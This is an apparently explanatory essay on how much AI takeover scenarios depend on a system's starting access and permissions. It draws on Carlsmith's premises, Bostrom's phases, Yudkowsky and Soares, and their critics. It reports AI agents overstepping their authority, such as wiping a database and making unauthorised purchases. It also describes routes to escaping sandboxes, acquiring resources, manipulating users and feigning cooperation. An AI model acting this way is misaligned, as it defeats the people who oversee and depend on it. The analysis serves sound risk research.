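# How much AI takeover scenarios depend on the system's starting permissions

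## Loss of control, takeover and starting permissions

An AI takeover scenario describes how AI systems could permanently gain the power to decide humanity's future, against humanity's will. The worry dates back to the early decades of computing, when Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised forms of it. Most scenarios begin with a system that can already act in the world because it has an internet connection, a budget, or people who follow its advice. Authors often assume these starting conditions without comment.

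A misaligned model tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what its developers and users intend. Intuitively, how dangerous such a model is depends on whether it runs behind a chat window, on a customer's laptop or inside its developer's data centre. Explaining why means splitting the takeover argument into its premises (a motive, a channel to the outside, the acquisition of more power, survival, and decisive strength) and asking which of them the starting position affects. That requires defining some terms.

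### What counts as losing control

Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions agree on roughly that much but differ on whether the loss must be irreversible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not mention permanence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment commissioned by a group of governments, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), keeps that phrase in the glossary, but the main text describes regaining control as either extremely costly or impossible, which includes some reversible cases.

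The two definitions give different results for a 2025 case in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European code covers the case because the user could not reliably direct the system, while the international definition excludes it because regaining control was easy. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the code cannot have been meant to include so small an event, since it treats loss of control as a "systemic risk" with a significant effect on the European market. That is a sensible reading of the code's purpose, though the wording still allows the wider reading.

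They themselves propose distinguishing three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain, as with the database, and they don't count it as loss of control proper. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can still contain it, perhaps at enormous sacrifice. In one scenario they cite, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal. People eventually pull the machines offline, and recovery is slow. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

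The scheme came out of a survey of 130 works, which yielded 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only twelve of the 40 gave enough detail for Stix and colleagues to estimate the economic damage. They classed eight of these as bounded and four as strict. The threshold separating deviation from the other categories is about $1.4 billion, which they took from a 2011 United States government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. These numbers warrant some caution because the scheme derives both of its axes, severity and persistence, from the same damage estimate. The graph therefore cannot show permanent outcomes that do little damage or brief ones that do a great deal.

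Takeover belongs at the strict end of the scale, but it does not require extinction. If humanity lived on, even comfortably, with no further say over its future, that would still be a takeover. Stix and colleagues left this kind of disempowerment out of their survey because it is so uncertain. Strict loss of control could also happen without a takeover, for example if a malfunction killed everyone and left no AI system in charge of anything.

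### Models, weights, compute and agents

One model could be used in three places because a model is distinct from the systems that contain it. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. A system, as Bengio and colleagues define it, combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, so a developer can build the same model into many systems. A model is distinguished by its *weights*, the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve the outputs. Weights are data, so anyone who copies them has copied the model. Running the copy also requires *compute*, which means the chips, software and data centres needed to train and run a model.

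The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an *AI agent* as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. The model produces text, and the software around it treats some of that text as commands, such as to open a page, run a program or send a message. A *sandbox* restricts what a system can do to the outside world, for instance by cutting off the internet or limiting which files the system can access.

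When a typical commercial agent works on a customer's laptop, a program there sends text to the developer's servers and carries out the commands that come back. The weights never leave the data centre. Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the weights for download, so a customer with enough hardware can store and run the model on their own machines.

### Capability, access and permission

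A system may not send an email because it cannot write one, because it has no email account, or because its operator has told it not to. These are limits of capability, access and permission, and people often confuse them when arguing about AI risk.

*Capability* is what a system can do given the means. Stix and colleagues use the term for performance under ideal conditions, with good prompting and ample resources, and add that a system's surroundings partly determine how close it comes to that ceiling. A high score on a well-equipped test therefore does not show what the same model can do with fewer tools. *Access* is the set of channels and resources the system can use, such as the internet, money, servers or people, which they call "affordances". *Permission* is what its operators authorise it to do with that access. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can reach a social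 media site and read posts but lacks permission to publish. A system may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, in which case it cannot publish until it is connected.

"Permission" can refer to what a model is authorised to do or what it is able to do. An operator can withhold permission to publish by instructing the model not to, or by giving it an account that cannot post. For most office purposes the two are interchangeable. The difference matters in takeover scenarios because a misaligned model may, by assumption, disregard instructions, and the United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow them. It is clearer to call the read-only account a limit on access and use "permission" only for authorisation. Permission in this narrower sense still matters because an agent that oversteps its authority gives a monitor something to detect, while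 one that acts within it looks normal to anyone watching.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviews an experiment on how access and permission combine, the Missing Boundary study. Across 1,200 agent runs, the experimenters varied whether the stated limits on the agent's authority were intact or degraded, and whether an unsafe action was available. Agents overstepped in 55% of runs when the limits were degraded and the action was available. In the other three conditions, the rate was between zero and just over 9%. The agents therefore mostly respected clear limits even when they could break them. However, the effects were small and confined to a test environment, and a model with a settled motive to break the limits might behave differently.

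Stix and colleagues base their policy advice on such external factors because researchers do not yet agree which capabilities would suffice for loss of control. They ask policymakers to look at an AI system's *deployment context*, affordances and permissions. Deployment context covers both what the system is used for and where. A model that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps select the army's targets share an environment, but the consequences of failure would differ greatly. They class AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, alongside critical infrastructure and the military.

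The second international report, by Bengio and colleagues, contains a very similar list. The 2025 edition had named two requirements for loss of control, that systems have the capabilities to undermine control and that they use them. Bengio and colleagues add an enabling deployment environment as a further factor and describe it by *criticality*, *access* and *permissions*. "Access" is what the *Playbook* calls "affordances", and "permissions" is the same in both. "Criticality" is the importance of whatever the system interacts with, and it covers the part of the *Playbook*'s "deployment context" that concerns the stakes. The intended use moves into the definition of a deployment environment. Bengio and colleagues cite the *Playbook* for the list, and Stix belonged to their writing group, so the two documents amount to one proposal and should not count as independent support for it.

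*Starting permissions* are the access and permissions a system holds when a scenario begins. The 2026 report describes environments in which systems "have or can gain" the access to cause harm, and starting permissions cover only what they "have". Whatever a system "can gain" comes later, including most of the route to what Apollo calls a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough to cause loss of control.

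### Three starting points

It is more useful to describe a system's starting permissions by what it can read, write, spend and run than by its product name, which is a poor guide to them.

| Starting point | Read | Write | Spend | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | What a person types or pastes in | Text to that person | Only the compute that its answers use | Nothing outside its own computation |
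| Public agent | The web, and the customer's files and accounts | Files, code and messages in the customer's name | Whatever the customer's accounts and service plan allow | Programs on the customer's machine or on rented servers |
| Internal deployment | The developer's code, research and internal tools | Code and data that may go into later models | A share of the developer's compute | Experiments, training jobs and other agents |

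The *chat interface* in this sense is more restricted than most chat products, many of which now search the web or run code and so belong partly in the second row. It still gives a system some influence. Bengio and colleagues list personalised interaction through a chatbot among the ways a system can affect the world, since people read the text and may act on it. On their account, a customer-service chatbot lacks the opportunities that cloud access brings, such as creating new computing resources or copying weights out.

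A *public agent* is a released system that acts for a customer through tools and accounts. Its developer decides which tools it supports, but the customer decides what those tools connect to.

*Internal deployment* is the use of a system inside the company that built it, often before release and often on AI research itself. The system works close to model weights, including its own, but does not necessarily have access to them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists controls that an analyst might reasonably assume: caps on how much data can leave the network, weight access that needs several people's approval, automated monitoring with human audit of a minority of cases, human review of agent-written code before it is merged, and human approval for commands outside a pre-approved list. Some of these come from developers' public documents and others are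 modelling assumptions, and the paper does not claim that every developer has all of them. If they do hold, an internal system could have less freedom over any single command than a customer's agent running with its confirmation prompts switched off, although what the internal system can reach is worth far more.

### Two hard cases

A user might let an agent act through all her logins and ask it to tidy her calendar. The same logins open her bank, her mail and her employer's code. The agent's starting access is everything the logins open, but its starting permission covers only the calendar. The bank doesn't enforce this difference, because its server receives the same credentials whether the user or the agent sends them. In a mild but real case reported by Stix and colleagues, OpenAI's agent Operator bought an item for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI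 had trained it to ask for consent before purchases. They recommend the old security rule of least privilege, which is to grant only the minimum access a task needs.

Inherited credentials also mean that public agents can start with very different permissions. On a student's laptop, the agent gets access to coursework and a small bank balance. On the laptop of an engineer who administers cloud accounts, it can create servers and issue new credentials, which the Apollo paper singles out as a way for a system to allocate itself resources or raise its own privileges. If that engineer works for an AI developer, a publicly sold agent starts with permissions close to those of an internally deployed one.

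The other case is a system that its developer believes is isolated but that can reach the internet because someone misconfigured the sandbox. The system has no permission to do anything outside, but it has the access. If access means what a system can in fact use, the open connection is part of the starting position even if nobody has noticed it. A scenario that begins this way requires much less capability than one in which the system has to find and exploit a flaw in a working sandbox. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since some flaws are so easy to find that they are almost open connections. Bouke found open outward connections from supposedly isolated environments in 19 of 22 incidents, but nearly all of those reports exist because something got out, so they can't be used to estimate how often sandboxes fail in general.

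Bouke also offers a compact way to keep the two sides apart. Let *a* be the probability that an agent, on a given attempt, tries something outside its authorised scope, and *b* the probability that such a try takes effect. The chance of an escape on that attempt is then

*e* = *a* × *b*.

Training and instructions act mainly on *a*, while isolation and careful handling of credentials act mainly on *b*. In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, which puts *b* at about one half. In another, 23 of 25 runs included a prohibited attempt and only 3 succeeded, which puts *b* at about 0.13. Agents attempted prohibited actions at similar rates in both studies, but their environments allowed very different shares to succeed. These figures are rough because they count whole runs instead of single attempts and come from different tests.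 The two factors also influence each other, because what an agent tries depends partly on the tools it has and on what has already failed.

The study with the 82% figure compared agents that had tools with agents that could only produce text, which is close to the question about the chat window. Violations reached 85% with tools and 0% without them. As Bouke points out, the zero follows from the set-up, because no attempt can take effect without tools. We can't infer from the zero whether a person who read the text would have taken the action instead.

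## The takeover argument premise by premise

A person who acts on a chatbot's text fulfills one condition for a takeover, but a takeover requires several. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) set out these conditions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

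### Carlsmith's six premises

His argument concerns systems he calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, and that model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain by holding power over people. These are all capabilities, and a system could have them without having an internet connection, money or anyone to talk to.

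| Premise, assuming those above it | Probability by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
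| Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. The final premise is a judgement of value, that losing control in this way would drastically reduce how good humanity's future could be. Takeover does not depend on that judgement, so the nearest figure for takeover itself is the product of the first five premises, about 5.4%.

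In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not revise the probabilities he had given the six premises, which he had never put much weight on. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if a system that nobody would have chosen to deploy got out anyway. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

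Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both used the same six premises, and dividing the argument differently might have given both of them different estimates.

### Where access enters the argument

Access is not a separate premise in this list, but the word "deployed" implies some. Carlsmith uses deployment for the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains real-world influence, even if that influence runs through people who follow its instructions. A public chatbot and an agent with a customer's passwords therefore both count as deployed. Internal deployment is harder to classify, because a system that writes code for its developer's next model has real influence but has not left the lab.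 Carlsmith allows that deployment can be gradual, with many decisions that each give a system a little more influence, and treats it as a single point for simplicity. That is reasonable for estimating total risk, but it means that one probability covers systems with very different starting permissions.

Shorter versions of the argument can omit even this slight reference to access. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises under brief labels such as "misalignment" and "power-seeking". It omits the word "deployed" from the power-seeking premise, which is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals.

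Access also affects the alignment premise, because Carlsmith asks whether a system would seek power on the inputs it will actually receive, and the same system could pass that test in one setting and fail it in another. He compares this with hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The arrangement works because Bob has no access to the company's bank account and would probably face punishment for stealing. If Bob were a better hacker, though, he might get into the account anyway.

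Most of the dependence on access lies in the step from harmful power-seeking to permanent disempowerment, to which Carlsmith assigns a 40% probability. That step is large, since a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which did not threaten humanity's control over its future. To disempower humanity permanently, a system would need some combination of computing power, money, human labour, automated factories, secrecy and influence, and how easily it gets them depends partly on what it can access at the start. Carlsmith says that how much money a system can gain depends on its "starting position", its capabilities and its opposition. Similarly, one system might have to hack, buy or rent computing power that another already uses every day. Even a system skilled at machine learning may still need access to large training runs, data and physical experiments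 to improve its own capabilities.

A better position also has disadvantages for the system, because Carlsmith expects monitoring in the places that matter most to one seeking power, including laboratories, computing clusters and financial institutions. A lab that notices its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but a system that has already copied itself to an unknown number of computers is much harder to remove. The 40% combines three questions that are separate when comparing starting points: how much power a system can gather, whether people catch it, and whether they could still defeat it.

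### Five premises for comparing starting points

A different division is more useful for that comparison. It is a new one made for the purpose, so its faults are not Carlsmith's.

- *Motive*: some system would seek power that its operators do not want it to have.
- *Channel*: the system can affect something outside its own computation.
- *Acquisition*: the system can turn its first channel into resources or authority that nobody gave it.
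- *Survival*: the system, or copies of it, keeps running when people try to stop it, or people do not notice it in time.
- *Decisive strength*: the system, its copies and its allies can permanently overcome human resistance.

The motive premise covers most of Carlsmith's alignment premise and part of his premise about harmful power-seeking. The channel premise states explicitly what his word "deployed" implied. The premises about acquisition, survival and decisive strength split his long step to disempowerment into three, though a system that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage would probably have acquired something by then. This division assumes that someone has built a capable system, and it doesn't address whether a takeover would be bad.

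The channel through which a system affects the world can be as narrow as text. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that a highly capable system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it further permissions. Text is the channel here, and the extra permissions are what the system acquires. The distinction matters because it is much harder to show that a chatbot could use its influence over readers to gain control of a server than to show that it has such influence.

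### What a starting point can do to a premise

A system's starting permissions can supply a premise, so the scenario doesn't have to argue for it. For example, an agent that can send email from a customer's account already has a channel. Starting permissions can also lower the capability that a premise requires. If Bob's employer authorized him to make payments, he could steal without any hacking skill, although he would still have to avoid getting caught. Similarly, a system that already runs jobs on its developer's machines might get extra compute just by misdescribing one of those jobs, whereas a chatbot would have to persuade somebody to provide it.

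Some premises may not depend on the system's starting permissions. Moving the same weights from a chat window to a data centre does not by itself change what the system is trying to achieve. It also doesn't weaken governments or armies, so a takeover scenario still needs an explanation of how the system would overcome them.

The remaining effect is to *add a premise*, namely that someone really grants those permissions. This is easy to miss because a scenario usually presents its starting position as background. If *g* is the probability that a developer gives a system the position described, the probability of the whole scenario is

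*g* × P(takeover, given that position).

Assuming broader starting permissions raises the second factor and usually lowers the first, *g*. For a chat interface, *g* is close to 1 because companies routinely release chatbots. For a system with free use of its developer's compute and no effective supervision, any estimate of *g* needs justification.

Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The scientists confine them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. Once the chimpanzees can design vaccines or plan a winning election campaign, people who refuse to use them fall behind people who do, so the pressure to give the chimpanzees influence becomes hard to resist.

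The thought experiment gives good reason to expect that people will grant an AI system some influence, but it does not show that they would do so without safeguards, such as requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights.

### Necessary, or only helpful

The claim that AI takeover is impossible without privileged starting permissions is often confused with the claim that such permissions make takeover more likely. A single workable route to takeover for a system that starts with only a chat window would refute the first claim, however unlikely the route, but not the second.

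Both critics and defenders of takeover scenarios can misjudge how much starting permissions matter. When a scenario begins with an internet connection and a large budget, a critic can conclude that the danger comes from those assumptions only if no comparable scenario works without them. A defender may reply that any channel is enough for a sufficiently capable system. Even if that is true, access may still matter for the systems people are likely to build first, which may be much less capable.

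### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how both sides could be right about different systems. The numbers in the table are invented. The channel premise has a probability of 1 throughout, because even the chat system has a reader.

| System and starting point | Motive | Acquisition | Survival | Decisive strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable, chat interface | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.00045 |
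| Moderately capable, public agent | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0036 |
| Moderately capable, internal deployment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.036 |
| Far more capable, chat interface | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0.22 |
| Far more capable, internal deployment | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 0.24 |

For the moderately capable system, takeover is eighty times as likely from inside the lab as from the chat window, because acquisition is 16 times as likely and survival 5 times as likely. For the far more capable system, the ratio falls to about 1.1, because its chances from the chat window are already so high that a better position can add little. Even a position that made acquisition, survival and decisive strength certain could only raise the probability of takeover to 0.3, the probability of motive.

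The absolute change in risk matters as well as the ratio. Moving the moderately capable system from the lab to the chat window lowers the probability of takeover by about 3.6 percentage points, and the same move lowers it by about 2.5 points for the far more capable system. On these numbers, restricting access prevents a similar amount of risk for both systems but leaves most of the far more capable system's risk in place.

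In the example with the moderately capable system, the internal scenario is more probable overall than the chat scenario if *g* is above 1 in 80. With the far more capable system, *g* would have to be above about 0.9. An author who expects AI systems to be extremely capable therefore makes a takeover scenario less probable by adding unusual privileges, unless those privileges are very likely.

### Limits of the multiplication

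Each premise's probability has to be conditional on the earlier premises, because the premises are correlated. Suppose that half of all systems have a 0.9 chance of acquisition and a 0.9 chance of survival, while the other half have a 0.1 chance of each. Each premise averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The correct probability of both is 0.41, because systems that do well at one tend to do well at the other. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

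A system's starting permissions may also affect its motives, because what an agent tries to get depends partly on how easily it can get it. Joe Carlsmith observes that most people would not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. His later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many different routes. If that assumption is false, a system faces a harder choice about whether to try.

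This matters most for the moderately capable system. If its motive were 0.05 in the chat window and 0.3 in the lab, because only the lab offered a realistic chance of success, the eighty-fold difference would become 480-fold. But close monitoring in the lab could lower the motive there by making an attempt look unwise. Holding the motive constant at 0.3 is a simplification, and it is unclear whether it makes the estimated difference too large or too small.

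*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that presenting the argument as a list of things that must all go wrong may bias readers towards low estimates. It suggests asking instead what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The objection has some force here, because tiny risks can add up across many systems. A hundred independent systems, each with the 0.00045 chance from the chat window, would have a combined chance of about 4.4%, higher than that of the single internal system. Developers use similar training methods, so real systems are not independent and the true total could be much lower.

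In practice, copies of one model can occupy all three starting points at once. If the copies share a motive and their chances are otherwise independent, the moderately capable model's overall chance in the example is about 0.040, compared with 0.036 from internal deployment alone, so most of the risk comes from the most privileged position. But the copies might also help one another, with one supplying access and another supplying money or human contacts, which would raise the total. Holden Karnofsky's argument that a large population of AI systems could be dangerous through numbers alone also depends on counting the copies together.

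### What comparisons of scenarios vary

Carlsmith's argument is deliberately general, so readers might expect published scenarios to give more detail about access. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?* introduces two comparisons covering seven scenarios, which are not an exhaustive set. In a survey aimed at leading researchers in AI safety and governance, participants estimated that three of the seven covered about half of existential catastrophes from AI.

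One comparison sorts takeover scenarios by how suddenly capabilities increase, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems pursue. A companion comparison covers the decisions people get wrong, the competitive pressure to keep deploying dangerous systems, the capabilities a takeover requires, and how far short-term fixes can correct misbehaviour. Initial access is not a separate variable in either comparison, but it comes up indirectly in the discussion of required capabilities.

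| Scenario | What the systems hold when takeover begins | Capability required |
|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box: one system suddenly pulls far ahead | Almost nothing | Enough to defeat all opponents from that position |
| Soft takeoff to decisive advantage: one project gains a long lead | The resources of a leading project | Very high, but lower than for the brain in a box |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story: the economy comes to rely on AI systems that only appear to serve people well | Factories, drones and other physical resources | Lower, because the systems can use what they already control |
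| What failure looks like, part 1: people gradually delegate their decisions | The authority people have handed over | Effectively none |

The pattern supports the idea that access can substitute for capability, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect because the scenarios vary several things at once. Scenarios with a sudden jump in capability tend to begin with a system that has little access, while gradual scenarios tend to end with systems that already run much of the economy. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the difference comes from speed and how much from access.

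The word "begins" also obscures a difference in timing. The brain in a box has almost nothing at the start of its story. In the gradual stories, the systems control factories and drones only years later, after people have handed them over. Those systems might have started with no more access than an ordinary commercial product, so their strong position at the moment of takeover is little evidence of their starting permissions.

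The companion comparison also constructs new scenarios by changing its variables. In one, a system of fairly ordinary ability has a single exceptional skill, such as manipulation or hacking, that exploits a weakness in human society. In another, medium-sized disasters leave people too weak to resist. None of the new scenarios changes only what the system can reach on the first day. *The Loss of Control Playbook* treats access as something people can vary, but only to recommend safeguards. The seven scenarios also omit an obvious combination, in which a system's capabilities jump suddenly while it is already working inside its developer with access to code and compute.

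## Whether capability can make up for missing access

In the invented numbers above, a far more capable system was almost as likely to take over from a chat window as from inside its developer. That result depends on the assumption that a sufficiently capable system can get nearly all the access it lacks. The assumption's best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their book is about superintelligence, which they define as a system better than every human at almost every mental task.

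### Any channel for good is a channel for harm

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could make a superintelligence safe by isolating it, for example by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. But nobody would gain anything from such a machine. Developers want cures for cancer and new technology, and to get them they have to let something out.

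Suppose the system may talk to only one person, Alice. If it is to give her technology that no human could have invented, she will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the system can then act in the world through her. Alice might break no rules, since following the system's instructions is her job. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a clever system being able to talk any gatekeeper into releasing it, though people often read it that way. They think it probably could, and Yudkowsky once won a small bet by role-playing the attempt.

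The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Anyone who builds a superintelligence wants some benefit from it, and so will give it at least one channel to the world.
2. The benefits worth having are ones that people could not produce themselves, so whoever is at the other end of the channel will act on outputs they do not fully understand.
3. They cannot check those outputs well enough to rule out hidden harmful effects.
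4. A misaligned superintelligence would have reason to cause such effects and the ability to design outputs that have them.
5. Therefore a misaligned superintelligence with any useful channel can do great harm through it.

The third step is the most doubtful, because some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention with checking a machine built by an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick us. But a simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however clever its author. A developer who accepted only such outputs would get some of the good and far less of the harm. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that this developer has given up most of what made the system worth building, because nobody can run a proof-checker on a new drug. So there is a trade-off between usefulness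 and safety, perhaps a very steep one, although the slogan about channels implies there is no middle ground.

"Great harm" in the conclusion is also weaker than takeover. A pharmacist can poison a customer through the same channel she uses to cure him, but this gives her no way to govern the country. Takeover still requires the acquisition, survival and decisive-strength premises, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the system's superintelligence for all three.

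They also make the practical claim that developers will not even try to confine their systems. Companies connect AI systems to the internet, let them run code and give them access to email because doing so makes money. If that is right, it raises *g*, the probability that a developer grants the position a scenario assumes, but it is not evidence that a system could manage without that position.

Governments could try to close the most dangerous routes, for example by making laboratories screen the DNA they synthesise or by improving internet security. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would find another route. It might found a religion or buy robots to build a secret laboratory, but they think it would most likely use a route nobody can anticipate today.

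That last answer is hard to test, because it applies to any list of defences, however long. It still has some force, because a club chess player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. But chess players start with equal pieces. If the grandmaster gives up enough of them before the first move, the club player wins, and how many is enough depends on the gap in skill. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect claiming that a superintelligence would be so much more capable than its opponents that it could win even if it started with very little access.

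### Bostrom's superpowers and phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an earlier and more detailed version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would help a system take control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Several of these are ways of getting access. Hacking can bring in hardware, money and infrastructure; social manipulation can win human support; and economic productivity can pay for the rest. A system might not need all six at the start, since one that is very good at AI research could use that ability to build its own social skills.

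Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. On that definition, it is close to a truism that a system with a hacking superpower could get into most computers it could reach. It is an open question whether any system would become that capable, and from what starting point.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. He defines them by what the system does, so the requirements listed for each in the right-hand column below are inferences.

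| Phase | What happens | Access it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes increasingly good at helping to improve itself | Its own code, and computers on which to test changes |
| Recursive self-improvement | The system takes over most of this work and becomes superintelligent | Enough compute to build and run each new version |
| Covert preparation | It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and escapes human control if it needs to | People to mislead, and some connection from its computers to others |
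| Overt implementation | It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition | Weapons, factories or other physical means |

The scenario's first two phases presuppose something close to internal deployment on AI research, with access to code and compute, though the scenario is often remembered as a story about a system that starts with nothing. The researchers grant this access willingly because they are trying to build a self-improving system. Capability replaces access only from the third phase on. A system could skip the self-improvement if human researchers trained it to the same level themselves and then released it behind a chat window, but that version needs an explanation of how they got that far without AI self-improvement.

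In a sentence quoted in Productivity Readers' summary of *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom also limits his conclusion to a superintelligence that has no intellectual peers and faces no effective safety measures arranged by humans in advance. Both conditions describe the system's surroundings. He believes that humanity's present intelligence would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, given patience, perfect internal coordination and no opponents. If so, a system needs superpowers mainly to overcome opposition, and how much opposition it meets depends partly on its starting position.

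### Power that comes from position

The reading-group summary includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis points out that the much larger increase before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. A superintelligence might have the power over us that humans have over mice, or it might be more like an elephant, which has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no control over what mice do.

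In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a related distinction between *capability*, which is skill at tasks, and *power*, which is the ability to change one's environment. They think the word "intelligence" conflates the two. They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and say that relying on them has clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). In their view, humans owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

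Narayanan and Kapoor use a diagram with two causal steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people worried about superintelligence treat the first step as more or less inevitable and concentrate on the second, trying to make sure that very powerful systems behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor instead concentrate on the first, and think that institutions, incentives and regulation can stop a capable system from becoming a powerful one. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends methods such as auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege. Starting permissions matter a great deal on this view, because granting them is one of the main ways capability turns into power.

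In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives reasons to doubt the first step. She compares a genius in the Stone Age with an average person in present-day America. The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from systems that let strangers cooperate, such as banks and the internet. How much of this a person can use depends on their role, such as whether they have a job, whether anyone listens to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. An AI system would have whatever role people gave it, which might be a small one. If it worked for a company, the company would probably keep the earnings.

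She points to the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the first atomic bombs. Adding John von Neumann, an exceptionally clever mathematician, did not remove the need for all that labor. She argues that anyone who expects a system slightly smarter than one person to outdo such a project at inventing weapons is therefore off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

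Grace's more direct evidence is weaker. She cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage far short of world domination. But few of those people are trying to gain power by any means available, and all of them are within the human range of intelligence. Grace anticipates the second objection and replies that the human range is wide. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 rating points, while the gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800. The second estimate is so loose that it could support either view. Even if the human range is wide in chess, a superintelligence might be far beyond it.

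### How each side answers the other

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that power comes from position and still argue that a clever system can obtain one. MIRI, the institute where both work, notes in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* that manipulation can be as simple as paying a stranger online to do a task without explaining why. The system needs money and a willing worker for this, but no legal rights. A system behind a chat window has no money, however. A public agent may have a customer's, and a system inside its developer would have to divert the company's funds or earn its own. Getting the first few thousand dollars is therefore a different problem from each starting point, even if everything afterward is the same.

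Another answer is that superintelligence is beyond anything in Grace's examples. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that they liken a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They add that machines could think thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves within minutes. The cavalry comparison supports Grace's argument at least as well as theirs. Modern soldiers are not much cleverer than the cavalrymen were, and they would win because two centuries of other people's work gave them tanks and aircraft. Speed and copying are better answers, since a large enough population of fast copies might do a society's worth of thinking by itself.

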